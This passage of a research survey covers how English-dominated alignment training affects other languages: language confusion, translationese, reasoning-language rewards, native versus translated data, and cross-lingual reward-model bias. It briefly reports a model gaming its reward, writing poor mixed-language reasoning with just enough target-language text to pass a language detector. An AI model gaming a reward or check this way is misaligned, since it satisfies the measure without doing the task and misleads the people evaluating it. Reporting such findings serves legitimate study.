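English SFT lowered the monolingual line-level rate by 8.4 points on average, and English preference tuning lowered it by another 3.5. The results varied widely by language. English SFT cut the Arabic rate from 94.9 to 54.1 percent and the Turkish rate from 92 to 64, but it raised Italian from 74 to 96 and Chinese from 68.1 to 82. One possible reason is that the training taught the model to answer instead of translating, which helped most in languages where translating had been the main fault.

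Even English-only tuning greatly improved cross-lingual answers, probably because the prompts for them are in English. A model that has learned to follow English instructions can follow "Reply in French." But in several languages, the same tuning made the model worse at replying in the user's language when the user wrote in it.

Preference tuning did more damage at the word level, where the English version lowered the pass rate by 5.3 points and the multilingual version by 2.1. Marchisio and colleagues suggest this happens because DPO tends to make both answers in a pair less likely. If common English words in the training pairs lose probability, rare or unseen tokens become relatively more likely and may appear where they do not belong.

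The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, but it does not fit their measure well. The word-level test for these languages counts English words, and common ones should appear less often if training has made them less probable. The explanation would work if the English words that appeared were mostly rare ones, but the experiment did not establish this.

### Switching off 100 neurons

Nie and colleagues restored much of Llama 3 8B's ability to write Arabic and Russian by removing parts of the network, which suggests that tuning had not destroyed that ability.

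They first applied TunedLens, a tool that converts the model's internal state at each layer into the tokens it would predict from there, to answers in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. In the early and middle layers, English tokens dominated the top ten predictions whether or not the answer later went wrong. In correct answers, target-language tokens overtook them in the last few layers, but this changeover failed before a confusion point.

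Next, the researchers looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is a unit that adds a fixed pattern to the internal state, with a strength that depends on the input. They scored each one by how much it raised the probability of the wrong-language token:

importance = log P(token, with the neuron's contribution) − log P(token, without it).

The most important neurons were concentrated in the final layers, but some also carried general meaning, so switching off the highest-scoring ones could damage the model. The researchers therefore calculated the same scores in the multilingual-tuned version and picked the 100 neurons whose importance had fallen most. They set the activity of these neurons to zero during generation.

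Across 14 languages, the share of lines in the right language rose from 35.7 to 77.8 percent. Choosing neurons by total importance alone gave 67.1 percent, and choosing those that most often ranked as important gave no improvement. Average accuracy on a logical inference test fell from 46.4 to 44.9 percent, and sentiment classification barely changed.

The edited model came within five points of the multilingual-tuned model, which averaged about 98 percent, only in Portuguese, Italian and Chinese. It reached 40.3 percent in Korean and 50.0 percent in Japanese. These figures, from Nie and colleagues' own tables, do not support their description of the result as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages. The method also needs a multilingual-tuned model to find the neurons, so it is more useful as evidence than as a way to avoid that tuning. It shows that much of the Arabic and Russian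 ability that seemed lost was still in the weights, but the model was failing to use it.

### Reasoning in one language

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, and the language they write it in can affect whether the answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. The reward covered correct answers and the required format, so it did not penalize switching languages.

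For R1 they added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

A 100-word chain of thought with 80 words in the target language scores 0.8, which is added to the rest of the reward. The model can then get a higher total reward by switching languages less, even if it solves slightly fewer problems.

DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of this reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. Language consistency deteriorated during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Math performance was comparable with the reward, and coding was slightly worse. DeepSeek-AI plotted the results but gave no figure for the loss, describing it only as a "slight degradation." The developers accepted this small alignment tax because people find the output more readable.

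That experiment provides little evidence about languages the base model knows less well. DeepSeek-AI acknowledge that R1 may reason and respond in English when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. Forcing such a model to reason in the user's language can reduce performance much more. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy dropped substantially when models had to reason in Yoruba. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) likewise reports that achieving up to 99.9 percent consistency weakened reasoning across languages. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. A user who needs only a correct answer in Hindi may therefore be better off if the model reasons in English and translates at the end,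 but a user who wants to check the reasoning would be worse off.

Newer training methods may reduce the trade-off. In *LANG* (2026), prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to keep to the question's language raised consistency from 23.3 to 85.1 percent but lowered accuracy by 11.3 percent. The paper's own method, which gives the model hints in the target language during reinforcement learning, reportedly improves reasoning without sacrificing consistency. The drop was measured on a three-billion-parameter model, so it is a poor guide to how much accuracy the largest current models would lose.

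*Think Natively* (2025) also claims nearly 100 percent language consistency and better performance for its M-Thinker models, which it trains with a strict language reward and a second reward for reasoning that matches across languages. But *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that when a stronger judge model supplied the second reward, M-Thinker often produced poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words. The text contained just enough of the target language to pass a detector that classifies each response as a whole.

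## Translated versus natively written training data

An answer can be entirely in the user's language and still read like a translation from English. Linguists call the traces of the source language in a translated text translationese. For example, the literal Swedish for "Let us take a look", *Låt oss ta en titt*, is grammatical, but *Kom så kollar vi* (literally "Come then we check") is more idiomatic. A literal translation can also change the tone. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (2026) gives the example of "get well soon", which sounds like a command when translated word for word into Swedish.

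Models can pick up such phrasing from the English that dominates pretraining, but alignment training can teach it more directly. Few languages have large sets of instructions and answers written by native speakers, so developers usually use machine translations of English ones for SFT. The translations also keep the subject matter of the English originals. For example, a translated answer about filing American taxes may teach the model nothing about Norwegian taxes, even if the Norwegian is perfect.

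### How SFT teaches translated wording

For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT minimizes

loss = − Σ log p( y_t | x, earlier tokens of the answer ).

Each SFT step pushes up the score of the example's next token, with a strength proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. The push is 0.10 for a token the model already gives 90 percent, but 0.99 for one it gives 1 percent, as it might in a phrase that Norwegians hardly use. SFT therefore pushes hardest on the wording that a fluent model was least likely to produce. One such phrase is *jeg vil se deg neste gang*, a literal version of "I will see you next time", where a Norwegian would more naturally write *sees neste gang*.

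In the on-policy training that Samuel and colleagues used, the model instead writes eight answers of its own to a prompt, a judge model scores them, and each answer gets

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / the standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. An odd phrase can become more likely only after the model has written it, and a model that would use it once in ten thousand answers will almost never write it during training.

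This protection has limits. On-policy training can't easily teach fluency to a model that lacks it, since there may be no fluent answers to reinforce. A judge that favors English-sounding phrases could also reward the few that a fluent model writes. One has to test whether a weak judge spoils the result.

### The Norwegian experiment

Samuel and colleagues tested this on NorMistral 11B, a version of Mistral Nemo 12B with further pretraining on Norwegian. They first trained it for one pass on 1,000 English prompts and answers, enough to teach it the chat format. From this checkpoint they made two models, both using machine translations of the same 10,000 or so English conversations and the same number of training samples.

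The first model was trained with SFT on the translated answers. The second was given only the translated prompts and was trained on-policy on its own answers. The judge, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo, scored each of these answers out of ten, using the original English answer as a guide. Its instructions covered correctness, style, safety, reasoning and length, but not fluency, and capped the score of any answer written in English at two.

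Five native speakers, all master's students, then compared these two models and Mistral Nemo itself. Each model answered 100 prompts written by Norwegians, which gave 300 pairs of answers. For each pair, the raters chose the more fluent answer or called them equal, ignoring accuracy, completeness and length. The main result is that the on-policy model scored 67.5 percent against the model trained on translations, with each tie counted as half a win. About a third of these pairs were ties, so the on-policy model won roughly 51 comparisons and lost 16.

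Both models wrote good Norwegian, and the difference between them came mostly from occasional traces of English. When asked to describe Eurovision, one checkpoint of the SFT model began its answer with *Basert på opprinnelsen* ("Based on the origin"). Another began a sentence with "First held in 1956", which is nearly ungrammatical in Norwegian.

The on-policy model scored 91.8 percent against Mistral Nemo, and the SFT model scored 87.5 percent. Both models had extra Norwegian pretraining that Mistral Nemo lacked, which could account for most of these wide margins, so the scores are weak evidence about the effect of post-training.

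The experiment also did not include a model trained by SFT on answers that Norwegians wrote. The two NorMistral versions differ in both training method and the source of their training text, so the 67.5 percent figure does not separate the harm of imitating fixed answers from the harm of translation.

### Judges, starting examples and translation systems

To test more variations than people could rate, Samuel and colleagues trained a fluency scorer. They trained it on language learners' sentences paired with corrected versions, and on Norwegian sentences paired with versions machine-translated into English and back. Where the human raters had a clear preference, the scorer agreed with their consensus 85.5 percent of the time, compared with 83.2 percent for individual raters, so it is about as reliable as one more rater. On its scale of 0 to 100, the on-policy model scored 92.2, the SFT model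 85.7 and Mistral Nemo 65.3.

However, the scorer is a version of NorMistral, and half of its training method consists of distinguishing native text from machine translation. It may give higher scores to text that NorMistral would have written, so small differences in its scores deserve little weight.

The team repeated the on-policy training with eight different judges. The judges' own fluency scores ranged from 39.0 for Qwen 2.5 14B to 84.2 for Llama 3.3 70B, but the models they trained all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and that of its trained model was 0.067, though this figure is imprecise with only eight judges. The narrow range of the trained models' scores is better evidence that the judge's fluency had little effect, as is the 93.1 scored by the model trained with Qwen 2.5 14B. A judge can apparently recognize a helpful Norwegian answer without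 being able to write natural Norwegian.

The 1,000 starting examples offer a cleaner test of translation, since only their language changes. The final model scored 94.2 when trained first on the English originals and 91.0 when trained first on a machine translation of them, even though this stage lasts just 31 training steps and a full run of on-policy training followed. Making four passes over the English examples instead of one lowered the score to 92.8, a smaller drop than one pass over the translations caused.

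A better translation system reduces the damage. The team translated the 10,000 conversations with five systems and ran the same SFT on each version:

| Translation system | Parameters | Fluency after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Tower-Plus | 72.7 billion | 85.7 |
| MADLAD-400 | 10.7 billion | 82.4 |
| NLLB-200 | 3.3 billion | 75.5 |
| Seed-X | 7.5 billion | 73.4 |
| OPUS | 0.1 billion | 68.2 |

The best of them still left the model 6.5 points below the on-policy model. Translation may have improved enough since then to narrow this gap. All of these results are for Norwegian, which is a favorable case because it is close to English and had a well-pretrained base model.

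### Idioms suffer before grammar

A study of Swedish shows which parts of a language are most at risk. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, gave models pairs of sentences and checked which one had the lower perplexity:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p( x_t | earlier tokens ) ).

N is the number of tokens in the sentence. Lower perplexity means the model gives the tokens a higher probability on average, so the test counts the lower-scoring sentence as the model's preference.

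Some pairs contrast a correct sentence with one that contains a mistake. Others test 479 idioms. For example, Swedes compare apples and pears, and the wrong version has apples and oranges, as in English. A third group, from a popular book on anglicized Swedish, contrasts translationese with natural wording. Kunz kept only the pairs in which both sentences had the same number of tokens and the natural one was clearly better.

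The largest model was AI Sweden's version of Llama 3 8B, which had further pretraining on Scandinavian text. Its developers then trained it on English instructions that GPT-3.5 had translated into Swedish. The scores give the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred the better sentence:

| Test | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natural wording against translationese | 82.1 | 59.7 |
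| Idioms with no English or German counterpart | 92.0 | 84.0 |
| All idioms | 94.1 | 88.9 |
| Learners' errors in word choice | 90.2 | 87.5 |
| Learners' other errors | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| Swapped or missing words | 98.6 | 98.2 |

The translationese test has only 134 pairs for this model, but the fall from 110 correct to 80 is too large to be due to chance. A grammar test would have shown almost none of this change.

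Kunz also tuned two models of 135 million parameters. One, which had started from English, chose the natural wording 69.4 percent of the time before tuning and 50 percent afterwards, the same as guessing. She had Gemma translate the instruction data for these models and asked it to make the Swedish as natural and idiomatic as possible. This did not prevent the drop, even though she found little obvious translationese when she checked 20 of the translated conversations. The scores also fell early in training, so using less of the data may not help much.

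Like Samuel and colleagues, Kunz had no model trained on native instructions for comparison. She suspects that the formality of the training data added to the effect, since instruction data are often formal and technical while idioms are more common in speech. If so, formal instructions by Swedish writers might do some of the same harm. Her test also measures the probabilities of isolated sentences, which is weaker evidence about fluency than the Norwegian raters' reading of whole answers.

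SFT in a smaller language does not always make a model's writing less natural. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that Greek fine-tuning preserved or improved control of register (level of formality) in every model family it tested. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and this may have reduced the risk of damage. In one model family, an apparent loss became a gain after the researchers fixed a bug that had put a stray marker in front of correct answers.

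### How a translated test hides the damage

Whether models trained on native data outperform those trained on translated data depends on the benchmark. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, ran the comparison that the Scandinavian studies lack. They took Spanish, Russian and Chinese examples from Aya, a dataset written by native-speaking volunteers, and trained a separate model on each language. For comparison, they translated equal numbers of Aya's English examples with Google Translate and with Cohere's Command R. They did this for eight base models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen 1.5 families.

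The scores for Qwen1.5-7B show the general pattern:

| Test | Questions written in | Native data | Command R translations | Google translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (Russian reading) | Russian | 37.0 | 34.2 | 27.2 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| XQuAD (reading) | English | 34.9 | 24.9 | 22.0 |
| MGSM (math) | English | 40.9 | 38.1 | 40.8 |
| MMLU (exams) | English | 50.2 | 49.6 | 49.8 |

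Models trained on native data did better than those trained on translated data on the two tests created by native speakers, and much better on XQuAD, a translated test in which the model writes an answer based on a passage. The choice of data made little difference on translated math problems or translated exam questions from MMLU. But Gemma 7B did slightly better on TyDi QA with Command R's translations than with native data, and Qwen1.5-14B scored two points higher on translated MMLU with native data. A version of MMLU translated by professionals gave almost the same results as the machine-translated one.

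Translated exams can hide the damage in two ways. Their questions cover the same topics as the translated training data, so a model's lack of knowledge about Chinese law or school history doesn't lower its score. They are also multiple-choice, so they don't test whether the model can write natural sentences. MGSM similarly checks only the final number. A developer who trains and tests on translations could therefore conclude that the data are fine, while a speaker of the language could disagree after reading one answer.

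The advantage of native data on XQuAD is harder to explain, because the benchmark's questions were also translated from English. Strict scoring rewards short answers, and volunteers writing in different languages may have written answers of different lengths. But native data also scored higher under a looser rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer, so answer length can't be the whole explanation.

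Results on open-ended questions were less consistent. With translated questions and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Qwen1.5-7B scored 187.5 out of 250 after training on native data and 137.2 or less after training on translations. On questions written by native speakers, native data had no advantage under either judge. This is the opposite of what one would expect if native questions always revealed the harm from translated training data, and the choice of judge seems at least as important as the origin of the questions.

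### Bad translation or missing local knowledge

Chen and colleagues also tried to find out whether native data help because of their wording or their content. They translated the native Chinese and Russian examples into English and back. The resulting examples keep the local content but have gone through machine translation twice.

On CMMLU, models trained on round-trip examples beat those trained on translated English examples in all ten comparisons. For Qwen1.5-7B with Google Translate, native data scored 72.3, round-trip data 70.5 and translated English data 67.6. Local content would then account for 2.9 points of the gap between native and translated English data, and translation for 1.8. When Command R did the translation, round-trip data scored 68.9 and translated English data 68.4, so nearly all of the gap came from translation. On Russian reading, round-trip data was ahead in only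 six of ten comparisons, and the Russian set had only 423 examples.

Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge probably matters more than translation defects. That seems right for most models on the Chinese exams. It doesn't conflict with the Norwegian and Swedish results, because the Chinese exams test knowledge of China and don't grade natural phrasing.

Lowering the learning rate by a factor of 100, which makes each training step smaller, closed the gap on CMMLU for Qwen1.5-7B, with all three versions scoring about 72. On TyDi QA, the gap closed because the model gained less from any of the data. All three versions fell to between 22 and 23, far below the 37.0 that the version trained on native data had scored at the higher rate.

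The Basque evaluation by Sainz and colleagues gives another reason to prefer native tests. They compared benchmark rankings of their models with the 1,680 participants' ranking. The two matched especially closely for tests originally written in Basque, such as official language exams and local trivia. Average scores on translated Spanish tests did not correlate with the participants' ranking.

### When translated data help

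The Norwegian and Swedish models were already fluent before alignment training, so the training could make them less fluent. The Basque experiments started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which wrote Basque so badly that even imperfect training text improved it considerably. Participants rated linguistic quality separately from content, on a scale where the average model gets 1,000. The original model scored 783. Training it on machine-translated Basque instructions alone raised its score to 943, training it on native Basque text alone raised it to 974, and using both raised it to 1,034.

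Once a model had plenty of native text, translated instructions were no longer clearly useful for its language. In models that started from a base version, English instructions produced better Basque than translated Basque ones:

| Starting model, with Basque text in the training | English instructions | Translated Basque instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 1,027 | 1,002 |
| Llama 3.1 base, already adapted to Basque | 1,026 | 994 |
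| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 1,036 | 1,034 |

The first two gaps exceed the margins of error, but they are small. By the formula Sainz and colleagues give, a lead of 32 points means that participants would prefer the better model's language about 52 percent of the time. Possible causes include translationese and plain errors, such as an instruction to translate a sentence into English that became an instruction to translate it into Basque. No large set of native Basque instructions existed, so the team could not test what better data would have done.

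Translation is even less reliable for the smallest languages. In *LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages* (2024), evaluators rated 20 machine-translated instructions in languages including Võro and Livonian. The researchers also had to discard examples that the translator returned almost unchanged. They judged machine translation feasible in some cases but "far from ideal" for instructions.

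### What native data cost

Volunteers around the world spent a year building the Aya dataset, which has only 3,854 training examples in Spanish, 423 in Russian and 241 in German. Kunz's translated dataset has 456,780 conversations and took 144 hours to produce on an Nvidia A100, a data-center processor.

Preference judgments are quicker to collect than written answers, but large numbers of them are still expensive. Samuel and colleagues paid their raters 236 Norwegian kroner an hour, and each rater needed 15 to 20 hours to judge 300 pairs. In total, one evaluation cost between 17,700 and 23,600 kroner. InstructGPT had 33,000 ranked prompts. Collecting one judgment on each of that many pairs at the same pace would take 1,650 to 2,200 hours and cost roughly 390,000 to 520,000 kroner. Sainz and colleagues collected their 12,890 Basque judgments in 14 days by offering prizes, though they had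 to find and ban participants who clicked through just for the rewards.

One cheaper compromise, used in earlier work that Chen and colleagues mention, is to translate only the questions and have GPT write the answers directly in the target language. This avoids translated answers but requires a model that is already fluent in that language. Another is to use translations as negative examples, as Dang and colleagues did when they used translated answers as the worse response in each preference pair.

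It remains unclear how much native preference data would improve on translated pairs. Hong and colleagues trained their reward models on English comparisons or translations of them, never on comparisons by native speakers. Sainz and colleagues released their Basque preferences but did not train on them. Tuning one Basque model on those judgments and another on an equal number of translated English ones would test this directly.

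## English norms in preference data and the naturalness of other languages

Raters who rank two answers judge correctness, but they also favor a certain structure, level of politeness and degree of directness. When most of the ranked text is English, preference tuning may carry these habits into languages whose readers expect something else.

### From raters to answers

Developers seldom report who their raters are. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI described InstructGPT's labelers, who were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia, but that most human-written preference datasets since then lack these details. Often the rater is another model. GPT-4 ranked the answers for Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr, and a model's rankings reflect whatever norms it acquired in its own training.

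The reward model learns any feature that helps it predict which answer raters chose. If raters usually choose the more direct of two otherwise equal answers, it learns to score directness higher. This preference may carry over when developers use the reward model on Japanese prompts, and training would then make blunt Japanese answers more likely even where a Japanese reader expects a softer one. Tuning on English prompts alone could have a similar effect, since the language model uses the same weights for both languages.

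Most of the evidence concerns single steps of this route. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) gives a Chinese example of the last step, the model's writing. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a school essay about a ping-pong contest that ended with 胜利者被宣布出来, "the winner was announced." The sentence is grammatical, but Chinese uses the passive far less than English does, and here it sounds too formal. After the researchers trained the model to write more naturally, its essay on the same theme said who had won and how.

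### Measuring an English accent

Native speakers also write odd passives, so a single one proves little. Guo and colleagues therefore compare large collections of text written by models and text written by native speakers.

Their first measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between word distributions. If P(w) is the share of word w in the human text, Q(w) its share in the model's text and M(w) the average of the two, then

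JSD = ½ Σ P(w) · log( P(w) / M(w) ) + ½ Σ Q(w) · log( Q(w) / M(w) ).

For example, if a vocabulary has only two words, and people use the first 80 percent of the time while the model uses it 50 percent of the time, the divergence is about 0.07 with base-2 logarithms. It would be 0 if the model used each word as often as people do, and 1 if the model's text and the human text had no words in common.

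The second measure compares sentence structure. A parser turns each sentence into a dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on. In "Dogs chase cats," both nouns depend on the verb. Each word is first labeled with its part of speech. In each of two further rounds, each word's label is expanded to include the labels of its neighbors in the tree, so "noun" becomes "noun attached to a verb" and then "noun attached to a verb with two nouns." The similarity K of two trees is the number of matching pairs of labels, added up over the three stages. "Dogs bark" and "Children sleep" have two matches at every stage, so K is 6. "Dogs bark" and "Dogs chase cats" have three matches, then two, then none, so K is 5.

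The syntactic divergence is then

average K among human sentences + average K among model sentences − 2 · average K between human and model sentences.

It is close to zero when human and model sentences resemble each other as much as they resemble sentences from their own group.

The researchers chose 3,722 topics with Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and French, and asked six instruction-tuned models to describe each topic in each language. The human row below compares separate samples of Wikipedia text with each other. All values are percentages, and lower ones mean more natural text.

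| Text | English words | English syntax | Chinese words | Chinese syntax | French words | French syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23.07 | 3.53 | 25.91 | 2.93 | 24.25 | 3.22 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 30.36 | 22.19 | 41.00 | 23.33 | 38.35 | 24.21 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.31 | 13.67 | 37.08 | 20.66 | 31.18 | 12.10 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 23.30 | 13.56 | 39.02 | 17.29 | 28.73 | 12.72 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 25.12 | 14.77 | 34.78 | 12.84 | 31.34 | 14.72 |
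| Llama 3 8B | 29.00 | 17.72 | 36.88 | 15.45 | 32.22 | 17.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.79 | 16.80 | 33.29 | 10.32 | 31.52 | 11.27 |

Every model's word choice was closest to human text in English and furthest from it in Chinese. Model scores exceeded the human score by 0.2 to 7.3 points in English, 4.5 to 14.1 in French and 7.4 to 15.1 in Chinese.

The syntax scores don't follow this pattern. Llama 3.1's divergence from native writing was 10.32 in Chinese and 16.80 in English, but Guo and colleagues warn against comparing these values across languages because the grammar scheme describes some languages in more detail than others. The scores therefore can't show that the models' grammar is worse outside English. All six models differ from native writers even in English, so part of the divergence must come from a general machine style rather than the influence of English.

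Counts of particular patterns are better evidence of English influence. Among 40,000 short word sequences, two adjectives joined by "and" appeared 37 times in native English, 4 times in native Chinese and 22 times in Llama 3.1's Chinese. Passives such as "he was appointed" appeared 175, 10 and 56 times, respectively. But the researchers picked these patterns as illustrations, so the counts do not measure how much of the total divergence comes from English.

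The results also do not show that alignment training caused it. The researchers tested no base models, and they suspect that Qwen's poor scores come from synthetic text in its pretraining data. They could not check their measures against human judgments because the annotators they recruited found it hard to judge naturalness from individual answers.

### Using translated wording as the worse answer

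Whatever the cause, preference tuning can reduce the divergence. Guo and colleagues collected essays and answers to general questions, all originally written in Chinese. They had a model translate each text into English and back, then trained with DPO, using the original as the better answer and the round-trip version as the worse one. The two versions have nearly the same meaning, so the main difference for the model to learn is wording. Dang and colleagues had also used translations as worse answers, but in Guo and colleagues' data the better answers were native text.

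The researchers trained two models that had already been through alignment. In the table, the first figure after training is for round-trip versions made by Llama 3.1, and the second is for those made by Qwen2.

| Model and task | Words before | Words after | Syntax before | Syntax after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, essays | 34.89 | 35.06 / 34.56 | 12.63 | 12.59 / 11.75 |
| Qwen2 7B, essays | 41.45 | 40.58 / 40.60 | 22.66 | 21.46 / 22.41 |
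| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 28.05 | 28.01 / 28.04 | 12.19 | 9.44 / 9.79 |
| Qwen2 7B, questions | 28.09 | 27.58 / 26.92 | 12.25 | 10.78 / 11.19 |

Fifteen of the 16 scores improved, though several changed by less than 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. The clearest gain was in sentence structure on the question task, where Llama 3.1's divergence fell by more than a fifth. Scores on the Chinese exam benchmark CMMLU rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points, so there was no sign of lost knowledge.

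The method depends on native answers, but the researchers found no suitable French dataset. After they removed short answers, Aya had only 958 French examples.

### Dialects, opinions and countries

Alignment can also favor one group of English speakers over another. Ryan and colleagues tested models on transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word and the other guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Each model read the conversation up to the correct guess and had to supply the word.

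Before alignment, Llama 2 was right about 5 percent of the time and Mistral about 8 percent, with a gap of about 1 percent between dialects. After alignment the gap was as large as 17.1 percent. Most of it came from SFT, which raised the accuracy of Zephyr's predecessor by 29.3 points in American English, 20.3 in Nigerian English and 15.2 in Indian English. Preference tuning changed the scores much less. All three dialects gained in the Mistral-based models, so this is not an alignment tax. The small gap before alignment is partly a floor effect, since the accuracy of a model that almost always fails can't differ much between dialects.

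In a second experiment, the researchers compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. They measured agreement as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for the answer options and the shares of respondents who chose them. This table gives agreement with the United States minus agreement with each other country, in percentage points:

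| Compared with | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other aligned models moved in the same direction. Agreement with the United States did not change significantly relative to agreement with Germany or Australia. The shifts are small and concern opinions rather than skills, but they suggest whose views the training brought the models closer to.

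The reward model could plausibly cause such shifts, and Starling's was certainly biased. Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score the same answer with each of 181 countries filled in. On average, it ranked 99.4 percent of the other countries below the United States. Its ranking of about 20 countries correlated at 0.93 with a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans and at 0.85 with a 2023 one.

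Yet Starling, the language model trained with this reward model, did not adopt its ranking of countries. When the researchers ranked countries by the probability each language model assigned to the same answers, Starling's ranking was close to that of its base model, Mistral, and barely matched the reward model's. This test is crude, because the probability of an answer also depends on how common the country's name is. The researchers say that questions about countries probably didn't come up in preference tuning, so the reward model had no such answers to score. Politeness and structure, by contrast, are part of nearly every answer, so a bias about them has many more chances to pass into the language model.

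### Reward models outside English

For *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested 25 reward models in 23 languages besides English. They translated an English benchmark with Google Translate and removed faulty items after human review. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher. Average accuracy was 3 percent lower than in English for general language models prompted to act as judges, and more than 8 percent lower for trained reward models and for DPO models used as reward models. Among the ten best models, the average drop was 6.2 points for chat and 2.3 for reasoning, where the right answer depends less on taste.

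Newer models have nearly closed this gap. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured 88.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and 88.1 percent across the other languages. They measured 89.7 and 88.8 percent for Nemotron, a multilingual reward model with 49 billion parameters. *CroCo* (2026) also reports that two recent models, one of them Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat the benchmark's original baselines. Scores are lower on MM-Eval, where Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 77.5 percent. MM-Eval includes tests of linguistics and language hallucination, according to *mR3* (2025).

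High accuracy on M-RewardBench does not rule out English norms in a reward model, because the correct answer in Hindi, for example, is a translation of the answer that won in English. A model that applied American standards to every language could get a perfect score. Hong and colleagues found that reward models trained on English comparisons usually beat those trained on translations, but they tested both kinds on translated English judgments, so the same limit applies.

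A reward model can also rank answers correctly in two languages but score them very differently. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight reward models and judges the same content in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, Italian and French the lowest. The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less text in Common Crawl (a rank correlation of −0.81). One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse of two answers accepted that premise. A Skywork reward model ranked the answers correctly in both English and Ukrainian, but it gave the worse one −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

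This shift should do little harm in ordinary preference tuning, because the training compares answers to the same prompt and a bonus they all share cancels out. It would matter if the candidate answers were in different languages, because the model could then get a higher reward by switching languages. Since English scored lowest, the reward would push the model away from English. The shift would also matter if a developer kept only training examples above a fixed score, because more of the Ukrainian ones would meet that threshold.

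Zhou and colleagues found that text a model was less certain about tended to score higher, but uncertainty did not explain the whole difference between languages. Translation may explain some of the rest. Only the benchmark's English text is original. Zhou and colleagues describe the translations as professional human work, but Gureja and colleagues report using Google Translate. If judges favor machine-translated text, that alone would raise the other languages' scores.

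There is some evidence that they do. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o pairs made of a human-written text and a version machine-translated into another language and back. They showed each pair in both orders and counted

bias = consistent choices of the machine version / all consistent choices.

The bias was minimal in languages with plenty of text and much higher in low-resource ones. GPT-4o also chose the machine version more often when that version's internal representation was closer to English. The pairs came from Belebele's parallel passages, so many of the "human-written" texts are human translations, but the researchers also found the bias on Aya's native answers. Their training method reduced it, in one test from 24.7 percent with ordinary SFT to 8.3 percent. Even the judge trained with ordinary SFT chose the human text about three times out of four.

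A judge with this bias could reward translationese during preference tuning. Samuel and colleagues saw no such harm in Norwegian, but their model was already fluent. A model that writes poorly in a low-resource language would produce many more translated-sounding answers for the judge to reward.

### Ratings from native speakers

The alternative is to learn the norms of each language from its own speakers. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) collected 81,014 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, from native speakers of 47 language varieties. Some prompts depend on local manners, such as how to ask politely for a second helping at a family gathering in a particular country. The answers came from models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, all since superseded. The answers averaged 4.01 for fluency, 3.89 for fitting the local culture and way of speaking, and 3.48 for general tone, so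 fluency was not these models' main weakness.

The Meta researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on these ratings as a judge. Training on all the languages improved it, but training on the English ratings alone made it worse than the untrained version across the 47 varieties. This looks like the opposite of what Hong and colleagues found, and the difference may be due to where the correct answers came from. English ratings help predict translated English rankings, but they poorly predict what native speakers think of answers in their own language.

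Next, the researchers used the multilingual judge as the reward model for another copy of Qwen3-4B. Native speakers of ten widely spoken varieties compared its answers with the original model's. They preferred the tuned model 55.7 percent of the time and the original 35.2 percent, and the average rating rose from 3.31 to 3.67. The researchers didn't tune a second copy on translated ratings for comparison, so the gain can't be attributed to the native ratings alone.

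The improvement was also larger when scored by an automated judge, a version of Llama 4 Scout trained on the native ratings. On the same ten varieties, its scores showed a gain of 0.86 points, compared with 0.36 in people's ratings. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that automated judges give higher scores to a "stylistic caricature" of native writing. If so, a model could keep improving its score by adding local expressions that its readers find overdone.

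## Safety training in English and its effects in other languages

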